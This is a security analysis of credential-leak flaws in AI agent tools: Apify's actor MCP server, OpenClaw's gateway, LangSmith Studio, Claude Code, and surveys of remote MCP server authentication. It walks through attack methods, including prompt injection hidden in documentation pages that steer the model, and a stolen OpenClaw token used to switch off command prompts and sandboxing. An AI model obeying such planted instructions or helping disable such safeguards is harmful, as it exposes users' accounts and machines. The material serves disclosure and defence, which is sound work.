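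Removing the token works only if the request goes to Apify's platform first.

### How an @ sign changes the host

Apify supplies the first part of an Actor's MCP address, which contains a host name ending in apify.actor. The publisher sets the rest, a path such as "/mcp", in the Actor's definition. The actor server fetched the definition from Apify and joined the two parts as text. Positive Technologies' *Actor MCP path authority injection leaks Apify token* (2026), which reproduces the original advisory, shows that the server did not check whether the path began with a slash or which host the finished address led to.

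In a web address, the host name, which identifies the server, comes between "https://" and the next slash. The standards for web addresses also allow a user name and password before the host name, followed by an @ sign. A program that opens `https://tools.example@stranger.example/mcp` therefore connects to stranger.example and treats "tools.example" as a user name.

Apify's part of the address didn't end in a slash, so the publisher's text could still change the host. The table uses `https://tools.example` as the trusted part.

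| Text from the publisher | Finished address | Host that receives the request |
|---|---|---|
| `/mcp` | `https://tools.example/mcp` | tools.example |
| `@stranger.example/mcp` | `https://tools.example@stranger.example/mcp` | stranger.example |
| `.stranger.example/mcp` | `https://tools.example.stranger.example/mcp` | tools.example.stranger.example |
| `/@stranger.example/mcp` | `https://tools.example/@stranger.example/mcp` | tools.example |

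The advisory describes only the method with the @ sign, but a leading dot should have worked too, because whoever owns stranger.example controls every host name that ends in it, including the one in the third row. In the last row, a slash comes before the @ sign, so the @ sign is an ordinary character in the path.

After building the address, the actor server connected to it and sent the user's token in the Authorization header, whatever the host was. HTTPS didn't protect the token, because it encrypts the connection and confirms that the program has reached the host in the address, but that host belonged to the attacker.

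The advisory includes a test of version 0.10.7 in a container with no network access. The tester set up a server on the loopback address as the attacker's host, then gave the vulnerable code a path that began with an @ sign. The code sent a made-up token to that server. The tester called the code directly, without publishing an Actor, so the test shows that the actor server would send the token, but not whether Apify's platform would have accepted such a path from a publisher.

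### What the agent had to do

The attack required the user or agent to inspect or run the malicious Actor, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-50143 Detail* (2026). Three parts of the actor server could open the connection: the tool that runs an Actor, the tool that fetches its details, and the code that loads tools from an Actor's own MCP server.

An agent that looked up only an Actor's description and price probably didn't open the dangerous connection. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists a version of the details tool that leaves out an Actor's MCP tools unless the agent asks for them. But an agent that wanted to use an MCP Actor would have a good reason to ask which tools it offered.

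The flaw has a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.1, which assumes that a user has to take part. It would score 9.1 if no user were involved. An agent that picks its own tools comes close to that, since the employee in the example only asks for a price comparison. The attacker would still have to get the agent to choose the malicious Actor, for example by writing a description that matched a common request. Apify's search favors Actors that do well on quality measures, so it might rank a new one low.

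### What the token opened

Apify's *API integration* says that an API token can access all the data in an account by default. Someone who stole a token could read the results of earlier jobs and run Actors at the user's expense. They could also change the user's own Actors, which might put other people at risk if those Actors were published.

Users can instead create a scoped token, which gives access only to the resources they select and can't be used to create or modify Actors. This limits the damage but also restricts which Actors the agent can use. If the token can run only three Actors, the agent can't use a fourth from the store.

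Upgrading the actor server does not cancel a stolen token. The user has to delete the token or rotate it (replace its value). During rotation, Apify offers to keep the old value working for 24 hours so that the user can update other programs. A user who suspects theft is better off declining, because the old value would keep working for the thief too.

### A valid token in the wrong hands

The token check worked correctly. Apify had issued the token to the user, and its API would accept the token if a thief presented it, because the token was valid. A stricter check of the token itself would not have helped, and neither would audience restriction, since the thief would use the token at the service for which Apify issued it.

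Apify's actor server failed at an earlier step, when it selected the host to send the API token to. A similar mistake, starting with a link, could send OpenClaw's agent gateway token to a stranger.

NVD classifies the Apify flaw as server-side request forgery, although the request went to an ordinary outside server rather than an internal address. The request was dangerous because it carried an API token.

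### An allowlist that compared text

Apify's actor server also had a flaw in how it checked addresses, CVE-2026-46341, which had become public six weeks earlier. One of its tools lets an agent read documentation pages, and the developers had restricted it to two sites, Apify's own documentation and that of Crawlee, a library for collecting web data. According to GCVE's *GHSA-JWP7-WG77-3W9V* (2026), the tool allowed any request whose address began with the text of either approved address.

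If the approved address is `https://docs.example`, this check accepts `https://docs.example/start`, as intended, but it also accepts `https://docs.example.stranger.example/start`, which belongs to the owner of stranger.example. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46341* (2026) lists a second bypass that puts an @ sign after the approved name. GCVE is less certain that this one worked, because programs differ in how they handle user information. A slash at the end of the approved address would have blocked both.

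This time the danger was the returned page. The tool converted it to plain text with simple formatting and gave it to the model, so an attacker could hide instructions in the page for the model to read, an attack called prompt injection.

GCVE's example is a page that tells the model to include a particular Apify token whenever it runs an Actor. The server accepts a separate token with each request, so Apify would charge the work to that token's owner. This is a weak example, because an attacker who already has someone's token can use it directly. Attackers might gain more by supplying their own token, since the user's jobs and results would then end up in the attacker's account. Either attack would work only if the model could set the token field, which the client software usually controls.

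A page could more simply tell the model to inspect a certain Actor and list its tools. Versions before 0.9.21 also had the flaw that leaked tokens, so this instruction alone might have sent the user's token to the attacker. No public record describes anyone combining the two flaws.

An attacker first had to get the lookalike address to the agent, perhaps in a forum post or an email. The flaw mattered most to operators who had given their agents only the documentation tools, since an agent with a general web tool already reads strangers' pages. The tool's labels may have added to the risk. A copy of the source code on Glama shows that the tool was labeled read-only and closed to the open web, and an agent program that trusted those labels might have run it without asking the user.

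The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.1, partly because the rating includes only a limited loss of confidentiality and integrity. As with mem0, the score doesn't predict what an agent might do after reading the attacker's text.

### The two repairs

Version 0.9.21 fixes the documentation tool, and version 0.10.11 fixes the token leak, which is the more serious flaw. An operator who stopped at 0.9.21 would still have been exposed to the leak, since OSV's *CVE-2026-50143* (2026) lists that version and every later one up to 0.10.10 as affected.

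GitLab's *CVE-2026-50143* (2026) is dated July 1 and names the fixed version. NVD published its record almost seven weeks later, on August 18. People who run the actor server locally may have an old copy without realizing it, because the standard setup downloads the program on first use. Apify recommends adding "@latest" to the command that starts the server.

The advisory on the token leak proposes a repair in four steps:

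1. Combine the two parts with a URL parser, which understands the structure of an address, instead of joining them as text.
2. Compare the origin of the result (its scheme, host name and port) with the origin of the Actor's trusted address.
3. Refuse to continue if they differ.
4. Remove any user name or password from the address.

The parser turns `@stranger.example/mcp` into a harmless path on the trusted host. If the publisher supplies a complete address, such as `https://stranger.example/mcp`, the parser accepts the new host, but the comparison in step 2 catches it. An automatically generated summary in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-50143* (2026) describes the change in version 0.10.11 as a check of the address's origin, which fits the proposal.

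For the documentation tool, INCIBE identifies the missing check as a comparison of host names. Version 0.9.21 presumably adds one.

### Checking the destination or cleaning the input

The developers could also have cleaned the publisher's text before using it. Rejecting every @ sign would have stopped the reported attack, but not one that used a leading dot, and it would have blocked legitimate paths that contain an @ sign.

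Requiring a slash at the start would have stopped both methods, as long as the server joined the two parts as text. But if a developer later switched to a URL parser and kept the slash rule as the only check, `//stranger.example/mcp` would pass because it starts with a slash. The parser would read the text after the two slashes as a new host name, and the server would send the token to stranger.example.

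OSV's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026) describes another tool in Apify's actor server, one that fetched the structure of a web page. The tool checked that the address began with http or https and that a parser could read it. This check is weaker still, because the address of a cloud metadata service passes it. Apify removed the tool in version 0.9.12.

Comparing the final origin removes the need to predict every harmful spelling. It also catches a change of port or a switch from HTTPS to unencrypted HTTP, which comparing host names alone would miss. This makes it the better protection for the token when the Actor address is fixed.

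The comparison can still miss a redirect, in which the approved host tells the program to fetch a different address. A program that follows redirects needs to repeat the check at each one before it sends a credential, as Docker does in a tool that lets agents fetch web pages. The comparison also doesn't show which machine a host name leads to. *SSRF Hardening*, part of the documentation for the agent framework Agno, notes that the framework's list of allowed hosts covers redirects for one web page reader but matches names, not network addresses. So an approved name that points to an internal machine would pass. This matters less for a token sent over HTTPS, because the receiving machine needs a valid certificate for the approved name.

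Nor does an origin check make the Actor trustworthy. A malicious Actor at the correct address can still return text with hidden instructions.

The advisory's repair checks the address in the function that builds it, but the code that opens the connection would still attach the token to any address it received. If a developer later built an address some other way, the check might not run. Comparing the origin immediately before attaching the token would check every address, however it was built. Cleaning the input earlier would still help, because Apify could reject a bad path when a developer publishes an Actor, before any agent sees it.

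### Whether anyone stole tokens this way

The page *CVE-2026-50143* from SOCRadar, a threat-tracking company, lists exploitation of the token leak as "Reported". The page says that CISA has not confirmed this, and it names no victim, attacker or incident. It also labels links to Apify's fix as "Exploit", so the "Reported" status may be an error.

The primary sources don't support the claim. NVD's record mentions no attacks, and the advisory contains a demonstration but no report of a real theft. OpenCVE's history of the record shows a rating of "poc" (proof of concept only) on August 18. HOL's *CVE-2026-50143*, based on data checked on November 17, doesn't mark the flaw as exploited either.

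A theft could easily have gone unnoticed. The token would have gone from the user's actor server to the attacker without passing through Apify's platform. Apify's console shows when each token was last used, but the owner can't tell from that time alone whether their agent or a thief used it.

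## OpenClaw: a link that gave away the gateway token

OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, also sent users' tokens to a host an attacker had chosen. It took the whole address from a link, whereas Apify's server took only part of the address from a published Actor. The stolen token was more dangerous than Apify's, because anyone who held it could run commands on the user's computer.

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released OpenClaw as Clawdbot. It became Moltbot and then, by the end of January 2026, OpenClaw, so public records use all three names. It connects to messaging apps, calendars, files and development tools and acts on them for the user. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) reports that the project went from 9,000 to more than 100,000 stars on GitHub in five days.

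### What the gateway token permits

OpenClaw's agent gateway is the local process that receives and carries out commands on the user's machine. It is not an LLM gateway like LiteLLM, although it also stores model providers' keys. According to Luz, it manages conversations with the model and passes messages between the agent and services such as Telegram or Slack. Companion programs on the user's phone or other computers can connect to it. Depending on the device, the gateway can use them to run commands, operate the camera, read contacts or capture the screen.

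Users can control the gateway from the Control UI, a web page that the gateway serves. The page communicates with the gateway over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so either side can send a message at any time. The page's first request contains the gateway token, a bearer token that OpenClaw normally creates during setup.

The token gives its holder all of an operator's permissions. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* advises users never to share it with anyone they don't trust, because a request for fewer permissions still gets the full set. A holder can read old conversations, send messages through the connected apps, change settings and schedule jobs. A scheduled job would presumably keep running after the user replaced the token.

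OpenClaw has two protections against a misbehaving agent. By default, it asks the user before running a dangerous command. Users can also make it run commands inside a container, separated from the rest of the machine. Anyone with the gateway token can change both settings.

### From a link to a command

The security company depthfirst published the flaw, CVE-2026-25253, on February 1, 2026. Its report, *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), traces the leak through three parts of the Control UI's code, none of which was dangerous by itself.

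1. The page read a gateway address from the link that opened it and saved the address as a setting. Developers use this feature to open the page on one machine and control a gateway on another.
2. The page connected to the saved address as soon as it loaded, without asking the user.
3. It sent the stored gateway token to that address, whoever owned it.

The page kept the token in localStorage, where a website's data remains after the user closes the browser. Anyone who had logged in once could leak the token later, even if the page was closed when they clicked the link. The link led to the victim's real control page, so the victim had no fake site to notice and no password to type. A malicious website could also open the link in a background window, without the user clicking it.

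depthfirst's demonstration used the token to turn off the prompts for dangerous commands and move the agent's commands from the container to the host machine, then ran a command there. The attack took milliseconds once the victim had visited the web page. OpenClaw's protections didn't help because they restrict the agent, not its operator, and the gateway treated the attacker as the operator.

*One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) describes a simpler last step, in which researchers at the security company Ethiack used the stolen token to send the agent a chat message asking it to run their commands. Ethiack's automated hacking program had found the flaw independently on January 26, after about an hour and 40 minutes of testing.

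GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.8 under CVSS 3.1. Neither depthfirst nor Ethiack reported an attack on a real user.

### Why a loopback address did not help

Most people run OpenClaw on their own computer, where the gateway listens only on 127.0.0.1 by default. The attack still worked because it used the victim's browser to steal the token and reach the gateway.

The theft used an outgoing connection from the victim's browser to the attacker's server, and a gateway's listening address has no effect on outgoing traffic. OpenClaw's advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026) reproduces, gives this as the reason gateways listening only on loopback were vulnerable too.

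To use the token, the attacker had to reach the gateway. A script on the attacker's web page could do this by opening a WebSocket to 127.0.0.1 from the victim's browser. The same-origin policy doesn't apply to WebSockets. Instead, the browser sends an Origin header that names the website, and the server can accept or refuse the connection. OpenClaw's gateway accepted connections from any website.

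The gateway could have rejected the script's connection by checking the Origin header, which the browser sets and a script can't change. The attacker would still have stolen a valid token, because it was sent to their own server, but they couldn't have reached the gateway to use it. The check also wouldn't have protected a gateway on the public internet, where an attacker can connect with their own program and forge the header.

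Browsers offered only partial protection in early 2026. According to Luz, Chrome and Edge had started asking for permission before a public website could contact the local machine, but not when the site used a WebSocket. Firefox's version covered WebSockets, but was on by default only for people who had chosen strict tracking protection. Safari blocked unencrypted WebSocket connections from pages loaded over HTTPS, including connections to the local machine. That would have stopped a script on an HTTPS page from using the token, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the control page from leaking it, because a local control page normally loads over plain HTTP.

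### Other attacks through the browser

Websites could also attack OpenClaw without a token. The program can operate a web browser for the user, and until version 2026.2.14 the local routes that control the browser accepted requests from websites. According to Rapid7, a security company, attackers could use this flaw, CVE-2026-26317, to open tabs and change cookies, among other things.

Luz found another attack that worked after OpenClaw started checking the Origin header. The gateway checked it only when a client identified itself as the control page or a web chat. It skipped the check for the command-line program and the phone apps, which don't run in a browser. A script on a website could avoid the check by claiming to be the command-line program.

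The script still needed a credential, but some users protect the gateway with a password instead of a token. The gateway normally allowed ten guesses a minute and then locked the caller out for five minutes. It exempted loopback connections from this limit, so Luz's script could try more than 300 passwords a second. At that rate, it could get through a list of 10,000 common passwords in about half a minute. New devices normally also needed the user's approval, but the gateway approved local ones automatically.

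The gateway treated a connection from the same machine as a connection from the user. A loopback address shows which machine a connection comes from, but not whether the user or a website caused it.

GitLab's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) describes the flaw as serious but conditional, since the attacker has to guess the password. This is fair, because the attack would work against a password that someone had made up but would take far too long against a long random token. Version 2026.2.25 fixed the flaw within a day of the report.

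Current versions of the gateway still approve local devices automatically, but they limit failed logins from browsers, even on loopback, and count them separately for each website. A malicious page therefore can't guess credentials at full speed or lock out the user's own control page.

### The confirmation prompt and later repairs

OpenClaw 2026.1.29 made the control page ask the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting to it. depthfirst lists 2026.1.24-1 as the last vulnerable version, while OpenClaw's advisory lists everything up to 2026.1.28. Both ranges cover the same releases, because OpenClaw's release list has nothing between 2026.1.24-1 and 2026.1.29.

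The prompt stops the token from leaking silently, but a hurried user can still approve an attacker's address. depthfirst also advises users who suspect a leak to replace their token.

SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover* notes that the Origin check came in later updates. The gateway rejects a connection if the header is missing or invalid. It accepts one if any of these conditions is true:

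- The website's host name matches the name in the Host header.
- Both the website and the gateway are on loopback addresses.
- The operator has put the website on a list of allowed origins.

Checking that the Origin header matches the Host header gives little protection against DNS rebinding, because both contain the attacker's domain name. The attacker would still need a token, however. OpenClaw now treats a general comparison with the Host header as a dangerous option that the operator has to turn on.

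The new check had gaps besides the one Luz found. NVD's *CVE-2026-32302 Detail* describes a flaw in gateways that rely on a reverse proxy to log users in. Until version 2026.3.11, a malicious page could connect through the proxy without passing the Origin check and get the user's identity.

OpenClaw also changed how the control page receives and stores the token. CVELogic's *OpenClaw's dashboard leaked gateway auth material via browser URL/query and localStorage* (2026) explains that the Mac app put the token and password in the web address when it opened the page, which then saved the token in localStorage. Version 2026.3.7 moved the token to a part of the address that browsers don't send to servers, removed the password from the address and stopped the page from storing the token permanently.

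According to OpenClaw's *Control UI*, the page now keeps a token only for the current browser tab and the selected gateway address. A link can still set a new address, but the new gateway needs its own token. This protects users better than the prompt alone, because someone who approves a stranger's address by mistake no longer gives away the token for their own gateway.

The page also ignores a gateway address in a link if another website has embedded the page in a frame. Otherwise, an attacker could hide the control page behind a harmless-looking button and trick the user into clicking "confirm".

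### Gateway addresses supplied by tools

Less than three weeks after the fix for the link, OpenClaw disclosed CVE-2026-26322, another flaw in how it handled gateway addresses. The address came from a tool call, and the machine running OpenClaw made the connection, not the user's browser. This didn't involve the control page, so the page's new prompt didn't appear.

OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's advisory, describes this as server-side request forgery. A caller could give the tool an internal address, but the connection would usually fail. A caller who could see the errors and delays might work out which addresses were in use, and could perhaps do more if the target also used WebSockets.

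The advisory does not report that OpenClaw sent the gateway token to these addresses. The flaw still has a CVSS score of 7.6, which assumes a high loss of confidentiality. That score seems high for an attack that usually ends in an error.

An attacker also needed a way to call the tool. OpenClaw's advisory says that usually only logged-in operators and trusted automation can call it, so visiting a malicious website was not enough. The advisory also counts people who can trigger the tool indirectly as potential attackers. An attacker might have been able to trigger it through prompt injection, but the advisory doesn't discuss this.

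As of version 2026.2.14, OpenClaw accepts an address from a tool only if it is a loopback address on the gateway's own port or the remote gateway address the operator has configured. It also rejects addresses that contain a user name, a password or an unexpected path.

The January repair had therefore covered only one way of setting the gateway address. It made OpenClaw ask a person about addresses in links, but it did not limit which addresses the rest of OpenClaw could connect to. Asking a person also works poorly for tool calls, because an agent often works while nobody is watching. The February repair added a rule that OpenClaw can apply without asking anyone.

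Two more advisories describe other ways credentials could leak. GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026) covers the command-line setup for remote gateways, which saved a discovered gateway's address without asking the user to confirm it. This could leak the user's credentials. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) covers a message-forwarding feature that could send the gateway's credentials to a loopback address supplied by the model.

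The message-forwarding flaw remained until version 2026.5.2. It scores only 5.5 because the credentials stayed on the same machine. But many programs on a user's computer can listen on loopback addresses, and a malicious one could have received the credentials. Accepting every loopback address is therefore too broad a rule for deciding where to send a secret.

### How many gateways were reachable

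Censys, a company that scans the internet, reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that 21,639 OpenClaw gateways were on the public internet on January 31, 2026. Less than a week earlier, there were about 1,000. Censys searched for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed any gateway whose page had a different title.

Censys found that most of these gateways loaded the control page and then required a token. It did not publish a figure for those that required none, so the count of reachable gateways is not comparable with Wiz's figure for LiteLLM gateways that accepted the example master key.

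The count also doesn't measure how many people were at risk from the malicious link. A gateway that listened only on 127.0.0.1 would not appear in the scan, but it was vulnerable if its owner had logged in through the control page. The public gateways were easier targets because an attacker who stole a token for one could use it from anywhere, without a script in the victim's browser.

OpenClaw's current defaults make it harder to run an open gateway by accident. The gateway won't start on a wider network address unless the operator has set up authentication. It also rejects blank tokens and the example tokens from its own documentation. In a container it still listens on 0.0.0.0 by default, but callers have to log in.

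### Similar flaws in LangSmith and Claude Code

LangSmith, LangChain's service for monitoring and debugging AI applications, had almost the same flaw as OpenClaw's control page. Its Studio page read a server address from a link and sent the logged-in user's token there. MITRE's *LangSmith Studio has URL Parameter Injection Vulnerability that Enables Token Theft* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-25750, scores it 8.5 under CVSS 4.0. A stolen token expired after five minutes, but an attacker could get another if the victim opened a second link. Miggo Security, which found the flaw, warns that LangSmith's records can include database queries, customer data and source code. LangChain fixed the flaw in December 2025, before it became public, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Studio now connects only to addresses the user has already put on a list, which is stricter than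 asking the user to confirm each new one.

In Claude Code, a project's settings file could change the address to which requests were sent, as Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) showed in *Caught in the Hook*. Claude Code normally asks whether the user trusts a new project, but it sent requests containing the user's Anthropic API key before the user had answered. MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) scores this flaw, CVE-2026-21852, at only 5.3 under CVSS 4.0, on the assumption that the harm is limited. That may be too low for a team, since Donenfeld and Vanunu used one key to copy files that other members of a shared workspace could have uploaded. From version 2.0.65, Claude Code waits for the user's answer before it sends anything. The fix doesn't restrict where requests may go, so a user who trusts a malicious project could presumably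 still give away the key.

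## Remote MCP servers: what scans and tests found

The flaws in OpenClaw, LangSmith and Claude Code each came from one developer's code, so they don't show how well agent tools in general check their callers. In 2026, researchers published three studies of MCP servers from many developers. In two, they scanned the public internet and found that 40.55% of live servers offered tools without authentication and that 91.8% of a smaller sample lacked OAuth. In the third, they analyzed source code and found that 46.4% of projects handled authorization insecurely. These percentages aren't directly comparable because each measures something different.

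### How MCP's authorization rules changed

MCP has had five versions since November 2024, each named after its release date. The first version left authentication entirely to developers (Dhamsania, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, 2026).

The March 2025 version of the MCP specification added authorization rules based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard. In this kind of login, after the user approves the request, the authorization server sends the user's browser to the client's redirect address with a short-lived authorization code attached. The code goes to whoever controls that address, normally the client, which then exchanges it for an access token.

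Model Context Protocol (2025) required every client to use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which ties an authorization code to the program that requested it. Before the login, the client generates a random secret and sends the server only a hash of it. To exchange the code for a token, the client has to present the secret itself, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it. PKCE matters for agents because many run on the user's machine, where a program can't reliably hide a permanent password.

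The March rules also recommended dynamic client registration. An OAuth client needs an ID from the authorization server, and its developer normally gets one in advance. But an agent may need to connect to a server that its developer has never heard of. With dynamic registration, the client sends its details, including its redirect address, to the authorization server and automatically gets an ID back. The rules required each redirect address to be on the user's machine or to use HTTPS, but an attacker's website can also use HTTPS.

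In June 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) classified MCP servers as resource servers, which accept tokens issued by an authorization server. It also began requiring clients to name the target server when they request a token.

The November 2025 version of the MCP specification introduced the client ID metadata document as an alternative to dynamic registration, which was still allowed but no longer recommended. The client's ID is a web address, and a file at that address gives the client's name and other details. According to the MCP proposal for this change, trust comes from the client's domain and not from an earlier registration. An attacker can also publish such a file, but only under a domain the attacker controls.

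The newest version of the Model Context Protocol came out on July 28, 2026. Its *Key Changes* (2026) lists dynamic registration as deprecated, although it remains available for authorization servers that don't support metadata documents. Deprecated features stay in the protocol for at least twelve months. If a login response names the authorization server that sent it, the client must now check the name before exchanging the authorization code. This makes it harder for a malicious authorization server to trick a client into handing over a code that another server issued. Clients also must not use credentials from one authorization server at another.

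*A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives March 30, 2027 as the target for the next version. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity as a priority.

Authorization is still optional in the newest version of MCP (WorkOS, 2026), so a server with no login complies with the protocol. A new version also does not change existing servers. Dhamsania expects servers from the protocol's first year to rely on assumptions that later versions dropped.

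### 7,973 live servers

Zhou and colleagues searched Shodan and FOFA, a similar search engine, for signs of live MCP servers, such as MCP's session header and the names of its standard requests. They excluded ordinary web pages, which left 28,715 candidates. A script then sent each one "initialize", the message that opened an MCP session at the time, and kept the 7,973 that replied in MCP's format. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

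Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29%) used a static token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers but didn't say how many. Most were tests or demonstrations that didn't appear to hold sensitive data, but one was connected to a company's customer database. The company had meant the server for internal use but had put it online without a login. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the exposure and obtained a CVE number, CVE-2025-61510.

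The count of 3,233 open servers therefore can't be read as a count of companies with exposed data, much as test systems and decoys complicated Wiz's count of LiteLLM gateways. Some services may also be counted more than once. The researchers removed entries that shared an IP address and port, but one service can run at several addresses. When they later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they discarded 387 as duplicates or overlapping installations. If the open servers contain a similar share of duplicates, the number of separate services without a login is well below 3,233.

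Duplicates affect the percentage less predictably, since they could be more common among either open or protected servers. The choice of search engines probably matters more. Zhou and colleagues note that Shodan and FOFA can miss servers on private networks, behind firewalls or behind content delivery networks. A company that puts its server behind a content delivery network has probably thought about logins too, so the true share of open servers may be lower among professionally run services.

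### Nine flaws in 119 OAuth servers

A server that uses OAuth may not use it correctly. To test this, Zhou and colleagues needed servers where their own client could register automatically, so they began with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration. They removed 387 duplicates and 32 servers that required no authentication. They couldn't test another 573, including 316 with strict company access controls. Seven more sent the browser back to the client before the user had done anything. That left 119 servers, about 5% of all OAuth servers.

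The researchers connected to each server with Copilot in the code editor VS Code and recorded the traffic. A program they wrote checked each login for nine kinds of flaw. Some flaws, such as a login without PKCE, showed up in ordinary traffic. To find others, the program altered a request, for example by changing the redirect address, and checked whether the server accepted it. The program raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand.

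Every server had at least one flaw. The table groups the flaws into the study's four categories.

| Category | Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic client registration | Accepts any redirect address from an anonymous client | 114 |
| Dynamic client registration | Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Delegated authorization | Uses PKCE with the agent but not with the outside service | 12 |
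| Delegated authorization | Trusts a return address that an attacker can edit | 7 |
| Open client environments | Lets a client omit or weaken PKCE | 81 |
| Open client environments | Doesn't show the user the redirect address | 72 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | Accepts a redirect address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | Accepts the same code twice | 6 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | Uses a missing or predictable state value | 3 |

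The individual counts add up to 335, not 325, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

"Delegated authorization" is the arrangement in the office example, where the MCP server holds a second token for Slack. Of the 119 servers, 81 used it. "Open client environments" refers to agents that run on machines outside the server operator's control and so can't keep a permanent secret. The state value is a random string that a client sends with a login request and that the response should return. If it is missing or predictable, the client can't reliably check whether a response belongs to a login it started.

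### How an authorization code reaches a stranger

One of the 119 servers let coding agents read error reports from a developer's applications. Its authorization server accepted any redirect address, a flaw recorded as CVE-2026-26390.

1. The attacker registers a new client and gives an address on the attacker's own website as the redirect address. The authorization server issues a client ID.
2. The attacker makes a link to the service's real login page, with the client ID and redirect address in it, and sends the link to a developer who uses the service.
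3. The developer opens the link, logs in and approves the request.
4. The authorization server sends the developer's browser to the redirect address with the authorization code attached. The attacker's website receives the code.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can then use the MCP server as the developer.

As with OpenClaw's malicious link, the victim sees only a genuine page. PKCE doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker started the login and so chose the secret. The developer's last chance to notice the attack is the server's consent page. A strange redirect address there might raise suspicion, but 72 of the 119 servers didn't show it.

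The researchers stopped before taking over any real account and tested the full attacks only in controlled environments. They obtained nine CVE numbers for the flaws they reported, seven of them for servers that accepted any redirect address.

An attacker can also steal a code during delegated authorization. Another server in the study let agents manage databases and sent users to a second company's login page. To keep track of where to send each user afterwards, it wrote the agent's return address into the state value, which passed through the user's browser without protection against changes. An attacker could start a login, replace the return address with their own and get a victim to open the edited link. After the victim logged in, the MCP server would send the victim's code to the attacker's address. Of the 81 servers with delegated authorization, 40 put routing information in the state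 value, but the researchers confirmed this attack on only seven. The others presumably checked the address or protected it from editing.

The third example, CVE-2025-69898, is a flaw in a server for a document workspace. The server accepted an altered redirect address and let the client leave out PKCE. Zhou and colleagues argue that the lack of PKCE made the stolen code usable, but requiring it probably wouldn't have stopped this attack, because an attacker who writes the login link can include their own PKCE value. A strict check of the redirect address would have stopped it. PKCE helps when the user's own agent starts the login and someone else intercepts the code. The 81 servers that don't enforce PKCE are open to that attack, which is harder to carry out than sending someone a link.

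### What the choice of 119 servers means for the result

The researchers selected only servers that offered dynamic registration, and the most common flaw was in dynamic registration. The finding that all 119 servers had a flaw therefore can't be extended to the other 1,310 OAuth servers, which didn't advertise dynamic registration. The researchers also left out the 316 servers with strict company controls, and this probably excluded some of the most careful operators.

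Of the 119 servers, 102 failed to enforce PKCE or to show the redirect address. Neither mistake depends on how the client registered, so the results would still be poor without the registration flaws.

It is also debatable how much blame the operators of the 114 servers deserve. MCP's March 2025 rules recommended dynamic registration so that unfamiliar clients could connect without manual setup. A server that accepts only pre-approved redirect addresses will reject some of those clients. The rules allowed servers to set their own registration policies, but contained no warning that an unrestricted policy would let an attacker collect authorization codes.

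### Padilla's smaller scan

Padilla searched more widely than Zhou and colleagues but confirmed far fewer servers. Padilla took addresses from eleven sources, including Shodan, FOFA, certificate records, code repositories and directories of MCP servers, and found 640 different live servers in four scans between July 15 and July 24, 2026. Of the 414 servers Padilla tested for security flaws, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth.

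A server without OAuth may still require a credential, such as an API key. Padilla lists static tokens and API keys among the methods found in the sample, but sometimes calls all the servers without OAuth "unauthenticated". Zhou and colleagues' figure of 40.55% excludes servers that require any kind of key. Using the same measure for both studies would make the comparison fairer.

| Question | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
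|---|---|---|
| What share did not use OAuth? | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| What share required no credential at all? | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |

The 464 servers in the last cell are those that answered the July 21 scan, the only one for which Padilla reports how many required no credential.

Padilla's method explains much of the gap in the first row. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it successfully answered the opening handshake without receiving a credential. This test excluded servers that require a login first, as OAuth servers usually do, so the sample will contain few OAuth servers, however common they are on the internet. Zhou and colleagues also sent a handshake, but they evidently kept servers that responded by asking for a login.

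The same method should have raised the share of fully open servers, but Padilla's figure is lower. One possible reason is that Padilla counted a server as open only if a caller could run a tool without a credential. Some servers answer the handshake and list their tools for anyone but require a key to run them, and Zhou and colleagues may have counted some of these as open. The studies also drew on different sources, and neither covers most of the servers on the internet. Padilla cites a Censys search from May 2026 that returned about 21,000 MCP endpoints.

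A server that requires a key isn't necessarily well protected. Padilla reports that servers with static tokens often accepted predictable or even empty values. Servers that did so were, in practice, as open as those with no authentication.

Padilla attributes the missing logins partly to MCP's history, arguing that its designers built it for local servers and added HTTP later. HTTP was not a later addition, since the March 2025 version replaced an earlier HTTP transport (Model Context Protocol, 2025). But developers could use that earlier transport for months before the protocol had any rules for authenticating callers, so MCP's history still helps explain the missing logins.

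### Servers that disappeared within three days

Padilla confirmed 464 servers on July 21, but 193 of them (41.6%) didn't respond as MCP servers on July 24. Padilla suggests that many were temporary, such as previews of unfinished projects, automated test runs and programs on developers' laptops.

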